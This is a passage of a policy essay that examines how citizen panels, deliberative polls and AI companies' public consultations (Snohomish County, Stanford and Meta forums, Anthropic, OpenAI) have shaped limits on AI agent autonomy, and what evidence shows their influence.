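Pop Stefanija and Heyman openly acknowledge faults in their design. They used guidance ethics, which is about how to bring a technology into society well and doesn't let people ask whether to use it at all. A juror who preferred a published rota of power cuts to an AI agent had no way to say so within the exercise. A panel on agents would have the same fault if its mandate began with "under what conditions should agents be able to", because that wording excludes a ban, the strictest limit. Snohomish's members did have the option of rejecting AI. Their one unanimous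 recommendation was that the county should use AI only when it is the best solution to a problem, after weighing such things as accuracy and accountability.

The electricity agents were also hypothetical, and no grid operator had agreed to use the jurors' ranking. People may rank households more generously when their own power won't be cut.

### How well members grasp the technology

Members of these panels had no trouble understanding what a system does to people and who should answer for it. The British jurors gave different answers in different settings and had reasons for doing so. In Snohomish, according to Al Hleileh, members asked what happens to their data when a supplier changes hands, and who is responsible when an algorithm influences a decision about a permit or a benefit. Hleileh, who briefed the assembly and was impressed, heads Civic Marketplace, which sponsored Barrett and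 Greene's article. His praise therefore needs some discounting, but the questions are good regardless of who reports them.

Jared Mead, one of the councilmembers who promoted the assembly, thinks its members probably know more about AI than the council that will vote on their proposals. He may be right, but that is a low standard if, as he also says, most elected officials have little idea how government uses AI.

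Panels seem to find numerical limits harder to set. One group in Snohomish proposed that the county stop using any AI system with an error rate above 15 per cent, and others preferred 5 per cent. Wanting a cut-off was sensible, but a single error rate can be very misleading. Suppose cameras read 10,000 number plates, ten of which belong to stolen cars, and the software misclassifies 5 per cent of both the stolen and the ordinary cars. It will flag nine or ten stolen cars and about 500 ordinary ones. The system would meet the stricter standard even though about 98 per cent of its alerts were false.

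Few councillors would spot this problem unaided either, which is a reason to have an expert explain what each proposed number would mean before members vote on it. For agents, the briefing would have to give the number of wrong payments and needless interruptions at each threshold, since an overall error rate would show neither. One Snohomish recommendation, which got more than 95 per cent support, avoids the difficulty by having the county audit riskier systems more often, but it leaves others to define "risky".

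### The rules they ask for

Panels on AI tend to ask for openness, human control, a way to complain and an independent oversight body. Members of the Snohomish panel wanted the county to tell residents immediately when they were dealing with an AI system, and to disclose when staff used AI to answer an email. They also asked for legal recourse for residents whose data leaked, and proposed a "human oversight board" of technical experts, residents and county employees to classify systems by risk and plan the audits. In 2020, a British panel on face recognition and similar technologies, the Citizens' Biometrics Council, had similarly called for stronger laws and an independent body to oversee them. It was convened by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute funded by a charity.

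These are mostly rules about who must know, check or answer for something. Members seldom specified exactly what a system may do before a human steps in, partly because their mandates were broad and probably also because 80 per cent of a group will agree more easily on a principle than on a number.

Even the clearest recommendations on human control can conflict in practice. Members of the Snohomish panel wanted humans always to make the final decision. They also wanted an employee to verify the result, and offer an appeal, whenever an algorithm's output harmed a resident. Suppose an AI system handles 1,000 permit applications and would grant 900. Employees would have to decide all 1,000 under the first rule, but check only the 100 refusals if the second rule stood alone.

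The second rule would save employees a lot of work, leaving them more time for cases where an applicant stands to lose something. But it wouldn't catch a permit that the system should have refused, and the neighbours would have to live with the building. The first rule would catch it only if the employee was still paying attention after several hundred correct approvals. The council will have to choose between these drawbacks or find a compromise, and it can't tell from the members' votes which drawback they mind more.

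The first rule would prohibit much of what makes agents useful. An agent that answers routine questions, books inspections and chases missing documents makes hundreds of small decisions a day, and members who voted for human control over decisions about residents may not have had those in mind. The second rule could miss harmful actions that aren't decisions about anybody. If an agent deleted the wrong folder while tidying the county's records, residents might not be affected until one of them asked for a document that no longer existed. A panel on agents would need to consider which of an agent's actions are hard to reverse, a question that arises less naturally when software only scores applications.

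### What the authorities did with the answers

The British juries had the most direct official use because the regulator that helped commission them was already preparing guidance on the same question and had the power to issue it. No official was obliged to reply to the People's Panel, and the Brussels jury had no real system to regulate. Belgium's government could pass its panel's messages on to the rest of the EU, but no single member state could have reopened the AI Act.

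Snohomish is the best test so far of whether a public body will adopt a panel's recommendations, since the council controls much of what the assembly discussed and two of its members championed the project. Sanford (2026), in *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies*, reports Mead as saying that the council probably won't adopt every recommendation but that he would be disappointed if it just filed them away. Assembly members presented their report in July 2026, and the council recognised their work, according to Richmond (2026), in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*. That recognition doesn't change how the county uses AI. New America's announcement of its November event, at which Mead was due to speak, mentions the 35 recommendations but no rule that the council had adopted because of them.

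Four months would be quick for any council to pass new rules, so it is too early to call this a failure. A bigger worry is that the council depends on the executive's staff to carry out whatever it adopts, and those staff had no part in the assembly. In the Spanish municipalities that Font and colleagues studied, proposals were far more likely to survive intact when both civil servants and politicians supported them. The Federation for Innovation in Democracy, an expert body on assemblies, was due to evaluate the process, though it was also giving the organisers technical help.

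The council could adopt most of the 35 recommendations cheaply. A banner telling residents they are talking to software costs almost nothing, and departments could add a line to their emails in an afternoon. An oversight board with the staff to audit the county's systems would cost money every year and could embarrass the people who bought those systems. If the council adopted the other 34 recommendations without the board, residents would have no independent body to check whether the council was following them.

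## Deliberative polls on AI agents

In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab had 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spend a weekend judging 38 proposals about chatbots (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). That forum is mostly of historical interest because chatbots only talk. The lab has since run three polls on software that takes actions, and these are the most direct evidence of what informed people want from AI agents.

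All three were deliberative polls held online in small video groups, which Meta says had 8 to 10 people each. Software replaced the human facilitator. It managed the speaker queue, prompted people who had not spoken, stepped in when someone was rude, and moved the group to the next proposal.

### Five countries on how agents should behave

In October 2024, Meta and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab asked 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey how proactive and personal AI agents should be, and how agents and users should interact. Another 1,033 people served as controls, according to the lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). The lab recruited each country's sample independently and treats the forum as five separate polls, which averaged fewer than 180 participants each.

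Participants rated nineteen proposals. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from the Stanford centre that houses the lab, describes their preferences. They preferred that users actively choose what an agent remembers, rather than have it remember by default or ask only once. They wanted agents to ask clarifying questions before producing anything, and to tell users when they were picking up on emotional cues. Participants were more willing to let an agent help with a user's relationships if the other person knew about it. Most of these proposals would suit a chatbot equally well, since they concern how an agent interacts with users more than what it is allowed to do.

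In one finding on autonomy, participants were less comfortable with agents completing tasks on their own when they couldn't see what the agents were doing. It is hard to tell whether they mainly wanted to see the work or to be asked first. A bill-paying agent that sent a message after every payment could meet the first demand but not the second, so a regulator would have to guess which rule the participants had in mind.

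Deliberation made participants view agents more favourably in most respects. More of them agreed that agents were saving companies time and resources and helping people become more creative, and fewer agreed that more proactive agents are intrusive. But fewer believed that AI would make people feel less lonely. In Turkey, the share of participants who had used AI rose from nearly 70 per cent to 84 per cent.

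The share of participants who thought AI had a positive effect on their lives rose in all eleven national polls that the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran with Meta from 2023 to 2025. The increases ranged from 1 point in South Africa to 12 in Turkey, according to the lab's report on India (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026) and its parallel report on the United States. People may like AI better once they understand it, but a briefing biased in AI's favor would have the same effect. Meta, which sells AI, develops the educational materials with the lab and outside experts. The lab's table gives no comparable figures for the control groups.

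Participants learned some facts about AI but still struggled with the technical side. CDDRL gives the example of hallucination, in which a model produces false or nonsensical output, and says the cause is usually flawed training data. That explanation is incomplete, because a model trained on accurate text can still invent a plausible invoice number. Someone who accepted it might expect better data to solve the problem and so see less need for a human to check an agent's payments.

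Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* gives a more favourable account of the same forum. It reports that people support personalised agents, provided there are transparency and user controls, and prefer agents tailored to their culture or region. Meta leaves out participants' discomfort with agents working out of sight, a finding that matters more for setting limits.

### Six companies and 503 people

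The Industry-Wide Forum of November 2025 dealt more directly with what agents should do. The lab brought together 503 people in the United States and India, and Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft sponsored the forum. Academics and non-profits, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing for balance and accuracy, and some also answered participants' questions.

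According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were open to the riskier uses with safeguards for privacy or user control, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent finalises an action. They also preferred agents to ask users about cultural norms rather than make assumptions. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants supported handing repetitive tasks to agents and consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with one.

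An agent that pays household bills belongs to the financial category that worried participants. They wanted the user to give final approval, which matches the approver role at level 4 of Feng and colleagues' scale. Meta describes people as more open to "agent autonomy" with safeguards such as final approval. That wording is odd, because an agent that has to wait for permission is less autonomous than one that doesn't. Participants were willing to give agents a wider range of tasks as long as a human controlled the last step.

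Neither summary gives percentages. Stanford's summary refers readers who want a full briefing to Alice Siu, the lab's associate director. Without figures, "openness" could mean that 85 per cent of participants accepted a medical agent that asks first, or that opposition to one fell from 70 to 55 per cent. A regulator could reasonably act on 85 per cent support, but would be rash to relax a rule that 55 per cent of informed people still wanted. The summaries also omit how far views changed during the event and whether a control group's views changed too.

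"Approval" could also mean several things. A family might approve each payment, a month's payments at once, or a standing list of companies the agent may pay. Asking about every payment could make people careless, and neither summary shows whether the briefing warned participants about this. If it didn't, they may have overestimated how much an approval button would protect them.

Siu promised another forum for later in 2026, with more companies and a wider range of topics, but no results had appeared by early December. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Understanding AI Adoption*, a page about a July 2026 symposium, lists only the 2025 forum. A seminar notice on Stanford's *Information Technology* page mentions a "recently completed" 2026 forum, but it lists the same six companies and links to the 2025 results, so the year is probably a mistake.

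### Glasses that choose what to record

In the same month, Meta and the lab held a poll on AI glasses, which can record what the wearer sees, and published much more detailed results. According to the full reports, 319 people took part in the United States and 261 in India, although Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* gives rounder figures that add up to 550. Glasses that control when they record are acting without their user, even if most people wouldn't think of them as AI agents. Participants rated three levels of autonomy, and the table gives the percentage in favour of each before and after deliberation.

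| Proposal | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| The glasses always process the surroundings and decide for themselves when to record | 18.2 → 16.0 | 52.5 → 39.4 |
| The glasses work out what to record but interrupt the wearer to ask permission | 41.3 → 46.0 | 70.1 → 76.1 |
| The wearer controls the processing, and the glasses record only on command | 72.5 → 85.5 | 81.0 → 81.2 |

In India, support for glasses that decide for themselves fell by 13 points. (The report's text gives the final figure as 29.4 per cent, but its table adds up to 100 only if the figure is 39.4.) American support started low and hardly changed, but opposition rose from 55 to 73 per cent, mostly because people who had been neutral or had no opinion became opposed. These are the clearest signs in any of the three polls that people wanted tighter limits after deliberating.

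Participants worried about leaks and about filming people who hadn't agreed to it. They made exceptions for emergencies and for disabled wearers, who would otherwise have to grant permission constantly.

The lab surveyed control groups in both countries, but its reports compare their views with the participants' only before the event. Some of the change in participants' views could therefore be due to that month's news. The lab has compared the two groups' changes before, in Chang and colleagues' analysis of the 2023 forum.

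Fewer than half of the Americans supported glasses that ask first. The wording may have reduced support for that proposal, because it mentioned that the glasses would "interrupt my experience", while the proposal for manual control didn't mention the nuisance of giving every command. The gap in support might have been smaller if the list had described the drawbacks of both proposals or of neither.

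Participants rated each proposal separately, so the percentages don't show which they would choose. In India, 81 per cent supported glasses that record only on command and 39 per cent supported glasses that decide for themselves. At least a fifth must have supported both, although one pair of glasses can't work both ways. Those participants may have been happy with either product, or may have tended to agree with any statement they were asked to rate.

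That tendency might also explain why 51 per cent of participants in India agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions, compared with 20 per cent in the United States. If the Indian participants meant it, the software moderator was not neutral, but if they were just being agreeable, their support for the proposals is probably exaggerated too.

The lab calls the Indian sample representative, but 63 per cent of it was urban, 62 per cent was under 35 and 45 per cent had a degree, all far above the national figures. Self-selection was also strong in the lab's 2023 forum, where the demographics looked better. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its opt-in panels, of whom 5,476 were interested in the event and 1,545 took part. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers by traits such as age, sex and education, and said the results could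 be generalised to each country's population. But weighting by these traits can't show what people who never join online panels think about AI.

Participants still had gaps in their technical knowledge after deliberating. The share who could define a language model's hallucinations rose from 38 to 55 per cent in the United States and from 39 to 48 per cent in India. Only 13 per cent of American participants and 16 per cent of Indian participants knew what kind of data these models use. These questions are a little unfair, since a person can know that an agent might pay a bill that doesn't exist without knowing the word "hallucination". A better test of whether people are equipped to set limits would cover what could go wrong and who would lose money.

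Before the event, 57 per cent of the Americans and 85 per cent of the Indians used a chatbot that answered questions only from the briefing materials. The chatbot could help people who found the materials hard to follow, but it would also repeat any slant or omission in them.

### Who should decide the rules

Participants in the wearables forum also rated statements about who should decide how people use AI glasses. No other poll on AI agents comes as close to the question of who should have authority over them. The table gives the percentage in favour of each statement after deliberation.

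| Who should decide | US, in public | US, in private | India, in public | India, in private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People themselves, guided by social norms | 67.9 | 83.5 | 71.4 | 79.2 |
| Governments | 38.9 | 15.2 | 74.1 | 47.3 |
| Companies | 23.9 | 15.2 | 53.3 | 42.4 |
| The AI assistant in the glasses | 19.6 | 16.0 | 50.0 | 41.5 |
| Nobody, as there should be no rules | 24.3 | 45.4 | 37.0 | 47.1 |

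About 80 per cent of participants in each country wanted workplaces and schools to decide for themselves. In the United States, that share was up from 63 per cent before deliberation. Participants worried about pupils cheating and about the security of data at work. Like the British juries on explainable AI, they gave different answers for different settings.

American participants were unenthusiastic about government rules even in public places, because they doubted the government's motives, its competence and its ability to enforce the rules. Indian participants supported government rules slightly more than individual choice, but at least 45 per cent supported both. Perhaps they wanted the government to set basic rules and leave the rest to individuals, as several participants suggested for private settings.

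Half of the Indian participants were willing to let the AI assistant decide how people use the glasses in public, down from 62 per cent. In the discussions, many of them imagined an assistant that uses maps to tell whether the wearer may record in a place such as a government building. That assistant would be applying somebody else's rule rather than setting its own limits. A similar question about payment agents should distinguish choosing a spending limit from enforcing it.

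The published list of possible decision-makers doesn't include a citizen panel, a court or an independent regulator, so the forum can't show whether people who have just deliberated would trust a citizen panel to set limits on AI. Americans who distrust both companies and governments might welcome a panel or see it as another body telling them what to do.

### A survey without deliberation

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that collects public views on AI, put similar questions to more than a thousand people around the world in the sixth round of its Global Dialogues. *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that about eight in ten preferred agents that ask before acting when the stakes are high, as with money, medical actions or family logistics, even if this made the agents slower. Among people who use AI at work every day, 94 per cent wanted a human to step in when the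 AI makes a mistake.

Global Dialogues runs on Remesh, an online platform where people answer questions, write comments and vote on one another's comments. It isn't a deliberative poll. The project's account of the sixth round mentions no briefing, expert sessions, small-group discussion or control group, so the round measured what people already thought about agents rather than what they would think after studying them. This method is simpler and faster, and it can reach several continents at once, but it can't show whether people would still want agents to ask permission constantly after learning how easily they might stop reading the requests.

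The wearables poll comes closest to testing that. In both countries, the average rating of glasses that ask first barely changed during deliberation. This suggests people's first answers on this point may be fairly stable, though their preferences about glasses are weak evidence of their preferences about bank accounts.

Support for agents that ask first depends on the alternatives offered. Eight in ten people worldwide preferred such agents in Global Dialogues, but only 46 per cent of Americans supported glasses that ask first. The Global Dialogues question seems to have compared asking with acting alone at greater speed, which made asking the more cautious choice. The glasses poll included an even more cautious option, and most Americans supported it. A regulator therefore shouldn't quote the eight in ten without the question.

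The findings of the Collective Intelligence Project and the Industry-Wide Forum are not independent. The Project developed its sixth round in close partnership with the forum, according to its post *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*. It also advised the forum and helped to check its briefing. Both found that people want AI agents to get their approval for risky actions, but this agreement would be stronger evidence if the two teams had worked separately, because shared framing of the questions could have led both to the same answer.

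The Global Dialogues round covered some rules for companies that Stanford's published findings on agents don't mention. Three quarters of respondents thought automatic refunds for an AI's financial mistakes were very important. Such refunds would give a family something like the right to undo a payment an agent had made without asking. Nearly half of respondents also thought AI should face stricter rules than ordinary apps.

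### What the organisers left off the list

Whoever writes the proposals for a deliberative poll decides how strict its result can be. Meta chooses the topics of its own forums and develops the briefing with the lab and outside experts. For the Industry-Wide Forum, the lab names some of the people who reviewed the briefing but not those who wrote the proposals. Reviewers can make sure that every proposal comes with fair arguments on both sides, but they are less likely to object that a proposal is missing.

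The industry forum's two guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Someone who thinks agents should have no role in medical decisions would struggle to express that view in answering either. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab said beforehand that the forum would improve "product market fit" and help build trust and legitimacy with users. This is closer to careful market research than to public decision-making, though there is nothing dishonest about it, and companies ought to find out what their customers want.

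None of the proposals in the published accounts of the three polls would have banned a type of agent or set a specific legal limit on what companies could sell. Under the strictest proposal on recording, someone wearing the glasses could still film anybody by giving the command. The statement that governments should decide how people use glasses came closest to a binding rule, but it left open what they should decide.

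Deliberative polls can ask about limits for the whole of society, as Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's own poll on Colorado's AI law had shown a month before the two company forums. Ordinary pollsters ask about such limits too. In August 2026, Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reported that 72 per cent of Americans supported pausing or slowing AI development so that each new model could be evaluated more carefully. Among the people who use AI most often, support was 78 per cent. The wording mentions a benefit of slowing down but none of the costs, so support might fall after a balanced briefing. A deliberative poll would be a good way to find out, but none of the companies' forums has published results on that question.

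### From personal settings to public limits

People's preferences for their own agents can help a lawmaker choose a default. Participants in the industry forum, for example, seem to have wanted agents to ask before taking medical or financial actions. A rule that made asking the default would give them that protection, and anybody who found the requests annoying could turn them off.

A ceiling is different because it also binds people who would choose otherwise. A woman may want her own agent to ask before every payment and still think her neighbour should be free to let his agent pay without asking. The American answers on glasses fit this pattern. After deliberation, 85.5 per cent wanted glasses that record only on command, yet 68 per cent thought people should decide for themselves how to use glasses in public. The higher figure is therefore not evidence of support for a legal ban on automatic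 recording.

Consumer questions are an even poorer guide to limits that protect outsiders. The proposals on recording referred to "my environment" and "my involvement", so participants answered as wearers, and the only permission the proposals included was the wearer's. Many participants still brought up the people being filmed. When the 2024 forum considered agents that help with relationships, participants also cared whether the other person knew. People can evidently consider those affected by an agent's actions, even when the organisers mostly ask about users.

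With almost no extra effort, organisers could ask each question from both sides, such as what your own shopping agent may do for you and what a stranger's agent may do to you. A participant who runs a small shop might let her own agent cancel orders freely but want a human to approve any cancellation a customer's agent tries to make with her shop.

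## What AI companies have done with public input

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all asked members of the public how AI should behave, but kept the final decision for themselves. A company can learn a lot from such an exercise without giving up any control, so assessing the public's influence requires comparing what people said with what the company then did.

### Anthropic's experiment with public rules

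Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written set of principles. In its 2023 method, an AI picked the possible response that better fitted a principle, and the model learned from those choices. That year Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tested whether the public could supply the principles. They asked about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023).

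*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 1,002 participants roughly matched American adults in age, gender, income and region, although the researchers screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants voted on one another's statements on Polis, an online platform, and could add their own after 30 votes. They cast 38,252 votes and wrote 1,127 statements, but they never discussed them with each other, so the process was closer to a survey than to a citizen panel.

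The researchers then turned the statements into a constitution in four steps.

1. They removed duplicate, offensive, unclear and irrelevant statements, which left 275.
2. They scored each statement by how widely people agreed with it. Polis had sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns, and the score was the share agreeing in one group multiplied by the share agreeing in the other.
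3. They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution.
4. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

The scoring rule protects minorities. A statement supported by 86 per cent of each group scores 0.74, which was enough to get in. A statement supported by everyone in one group and 72 per cent of the other scores 0.72, which was just too low, even though average support is the same if the groups are equal in size. But the rule favours statements that hardly anyone objects to, and people are likely to disagree about how much an AI agent should do alone.

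One of the statements removed as irrelevant was "The AI should report illegal activity". Huang and colleagues reasoned that a chatbot could not report anything. An agent with access to email can, so a panel on autonomy would have to consider whether such an agent should report illegal activity without asking first.

To test the public's constitution, the researchers trained one model on it and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two models scored about equally well on general knowledge (72.3 and 72.4 per cent) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2 per cent). The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a test that checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information. The difference was comparatively large for disability, perhaps because only the public's constitution asked for responses adapted to disabled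 people.

The results on harm are less clear. When human raters compared the models, the scores differed by 22 points, meaning raters would pick one model over the other about 53 per cent of the time. But Huang and colleagues call this score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it is hard to tell which model did better. They also had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution, and they left the model to settle conflicts between principles.

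Anthropic did adopt one principle from this project for Claude 3, according to the model card it published in March 2024. The principle encourages respect for disability rights, but there is no sign that Anthropic had ever opposed it.

### Claude's 2026 constitution and the 81,000 interviews

Anthropic wrote its next constitution, published on 21 January 2026, in a more conventional way. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) credits five named staff members, several Claude models and many other contributors, and thanks external reviewers. The software developer Simon Willison counted fifteen outside names in the acknowledgements, two of them Catholic clergy (Willison, 2026). In *Collective Constitutional AI*, its summary of the 2023 experiment, Anthropic had observed that a small number of developers set the values of AI models, with little opportunity for the public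 to weigh in, and this still fairly describes how the 2026 document was written.

Landemore, the theorist who defends government by lottery, argues that Anthropic has shown public input can work and lacks only the will to use it (*How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*). Anthropic could reply that the new constitution is a long, closely argued document, and that 95 ideas chosen by vote wouldn't produce one. But it could still have given a panel the draft and asked it to settle a few disputed passages.

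In December 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages in a single week. They talked about what they wanted from AI, whether it had delivered and what scared them, according to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*. When Anthropic introduced the interviewer, it said the tool was built to understand users' wants and needs and to gather data on AI's social and economic effects. This was research on users, and the company didn't present it as a vote on Claude's rules. It published the findings in March 2026, two months after Claude's constitution. Users could say that they feared losing control of their bank accounts, but the interviews didn't let them decide when an agent must ask them before making a payment.

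### OpenAI's ten teams and its rulebook

OpenAI announced its Democratic Inputs to AI programme in May 2023. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), nearly 1,000 teams applied, and ten received $100,000 each to build and test ways for the public to help decide how AI behaves. The ten teams produced tools for video discussion, for auditing models and for finding proposals that opposing groups could both support. One team's guidelines, including some on vaccine information, had more than 72 per cent support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike.

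The teams also reported problems that would affect a panel on agents. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI. Many found that opinions shifted often, even from day to day, which makes a single vote a poor basis for a lasting rule.

In January 2024 OpenAI said it would set up a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models and run pilots with the grant teams' prototypes. Landemore, who advised the grant programme, says it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support. But OpenAI continued the work. In February 2025 it mentioned that it had run pilot studies with about 1,000 people, and that August it reported the first resulting changes to its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave.

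OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible replies to each of a series of contentious prompts. A model given OpenAI's Model Spec ranked the same replies. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time, which OpenAI takes as broad support for its rules. The figure is weaker evidence of that support than it seems, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, which may partly explain the agreement regardless of what the Spec said.

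Where people and the model disagreed, researchers or software drafted changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. Participants never saw the final proposals. According to a summary by LLMBase, one adopted change allowed political content for broad audiences, but the company rejected requests to allow erotica and political content tailored to particular people. The adopted change seems to have been easy, since the Spec's ban was already directed at the "targeted manipulation" of political views.

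OpenAI's decision to turn down tailored political content was defensible. Participants ranked the replies to one prompt at a time, and nobody asked them to consider what would happen if a campaign sent a different message to each of ten million voters. OpenAI raised this risk itself, and it deserves some credit for publishing what it refused as well as what it accepted. Still, the company decides for itself which reasons are good enough to overrule the public.

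OpenAI also warned that public input is less likely to change rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy. The hierarchy runs from hard rules that neither users nor developers can override down to defaults that they can. The public therefore has the most influence over defaults that people could already change for themselves, and the least over the limits that bind everyone.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that public feedback has led to many changes, but it doesn't trace them individually. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and staff from across the company approve the final text. The Spec now includes guidance for agents, such as preferring reversible actions and keeping actions in proportion to the task. Participants in the 2025 study had ranked a chatbot's replies, so their answers were of little help in writing this guidance.

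OpenAI has since released the participants' criteria for good replies as a dataset called CoVal, which outsiders can use to measure how far a model departs from what these people wanted. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the criteria represent the participants and not OpenAI. Releasing the data usefully makes the company easier to criticise, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to closing any gap critics find.

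### Meta's promise to report back

Meta has consulted more people through deliberation than the other two. Its first large forum, in 2022, brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in the metaverse, its virtual-reality world. Its partner, the Behavioural Insights Team, called the project an effort to "decentralise decision-making" (*Who should make decisions regarding governance of a social media platform*). Meta itself promised only "non-binding recommendations" in an op-ed in The Hill.

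Berkman Klein Center's *Meta Ran a Giant Experiment in Governance. Now It's Turning to AI* (2023) reproduces the opening of a July 2023 Wired article about that forum by Aviv Ovadya, who researches technology governance. He called the process ambitious and noted that Meta had publicly committed to a similar one for generative AI. Meta says that participants in its forums question experts, and that it then receives the participants' survey answers and the main themes of their discussions. Its description doesn't mention participants meeting the people who will make the decisions. Such a meeting would cost Meta very little and would make it harder for managers to misread the survey unnoticed.

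On its page about the forums, last updated in March 2026, Meta promises periodic updates on how each forum is affecting its decisions. Its one concrete example is that the metaverse forum "played a direct role" in the addition of mute assist, a form of automatic speech detection that creators can use in public virtual worlds. Meta doesn't say whether it was already developing the feature or had doubts about it, so readers can't tell how much the forum influenced the decision.

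Meta has reported even less about what changed after its forums on AI. Six months after the 2023 forum on chatbots, its governance director wrote that teams had been reviewing the findings, which could help them plan future work (Broxmeyer, in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*). Meta's *Human rights report* for 2025 says that consultations, including the forums on agents, informed its work on AI, but its passage on them doesn't identify a decision that they changed. Some results may still be coming, since products take time, but three years is long enough for Meta to be able to name one change to a chatbot.

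The same report is more specific about how Meta responded to its Oversight Board, whose rulings on individual posts are binding. After a recommendation from the board, Meta gave users more detailed notices about restricted posts. The report also covers Meta's decision in January 2025 to replace third-party fact-checking in the United States with notes written by users. Meta's pilot forum in 2022 was about climate misinformation, but the company's account of the switch doesn't mention consulting a forum.

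### Consultation for show

These records support the familiar charge that a company gains legitimacy by consulting the public but gives up no power. The planner Sherry Arnstein made the general argument in 1969, when she classed consultation as "tokenism" if nobody guarantees that the answers will count. AI companies have an obvious motive to consult the public, since only 15 per cent of Americans in a survey by Anthropic said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Publicizing a consultation might raise that figure even if the company didn't change its chatbots.

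Critics add that the companies make their most important decisions elsewhere. Daly (2026) notes in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* that OpenAI has called for democratic processes to make key decisions about AI. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up their own standards body to coordinate safety tests and incident reports. Austin (2026) objects in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that the companies fund this body and that no public regulator oversees it. If the companies agree there on how to test agents, a forum about users' preferences won't have much effect on those tests.

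Even people who run these exercises share some of the concern. Huang and colleagues write that they don't take lightly the responsibility of "potentially invoking democratic legitimacy", and they avoid claiming that their participants speak for the American public. Siu, whose Stanford lab runs Meta's forums, praises the forums in *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025) but says voluntary experiments aren't enough.

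One reply is that public input can make a model better, and Landemore cites the lower bias of Anthropic's experimental model as evidence. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one pair of models, and Anthropic's staff could have written a principle about disability themselves once somebody pointed out the gap. It is a good reason to ask the public, but it doesn't settle who should decide when the public wants something that would cost the company money.

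A voluntary forum is more than most firms offer, and it would be perverse to criticise Meta more harshly than a competitor that has never consulted the public. Companies that publish their methods and data also give outsiders something to check. However, running a forum lets a company claim public support for its product, which a competitor that never consulted the public can't do.

### A decision the company didn't want

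Only a documented decision against a company's earlier preference would show that public input had real influence. Adoption alone proves little, because a company may adopt recommendations it already favored, just as governments can achieve high uptake by consulting panels on things they already meant to do. Both the company's earlier preference and the link between the public's answer and the change have to be on record.

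| Exercise | Documented result | Shown to go against the company's earlier preference? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public constitution, 2023 | An experimental model, and one principle for Claude | No |
| Anthropic, 81,000 interviews, 2025 | A published study | No |
| OpenAI, ten grants, 2023 | Prototypes and a new team | No |
| OpenAI, study of the Model Spec, 2025 | Changes to the Spec, with some requests refused | No |
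| Meta, metaverse forum, 2022 | Mute assist | No |
| Meta, forums on AI, 2023 to 2025 | General statements that they informed its work | No |

None of the six exercises passes this test. That doesn't prove they were a sham, because a company may have changed its mind without recording it, or may have had no firm view beforehand. The test is also hard to pass for a company that already agrees with the public. But the companies control the records that could clear them, and after several years of forums and surveys, it is reasonable to count the missing evidence against them.

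A company could pass this test without much difficulty. Before a forum on shopping agents, it could publish the default it intends to release, such as letting the agent spend up to 500 euros without asking. If the participants then chose 100 euros and the company released the product with that limit, anyone could see that they had made a difference. The company might cheat by announcing 1,000 euros when it had always planned on 500, so an outside auditor should check the announcement against internal plans from before the company commissioned the forum.

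## Which decisions about agent autonomy a panel can make well

A company or legislature that meant to follow a panel's answer would still have to pick a question that a panel can answer well. Suppose that one Friday night a criminal gang works out how to make bill-paying AI agents accept fake invoices, and that by Saturday morning thousands of households have lost money. The episode involves four tasks:

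- deciding, long beforehand, how much loss is tolerable in return for the agents' convenience
- finding out why the agents accepted the invoices
- choosing what to do that night
- judging afterwards whether the agents' makers, the banks and the regulator acted properly

Citizen panels are well placed to decide how much loss from AI agents is tolerable, because the answer depends on what people care about. They are not suited to finding the fault that caused a loss, which takes engineers who can read the agents' logs and work within hours. When the fault allows fraud, panel members would also need to be told how the fraud works, and one of them might pass that on.

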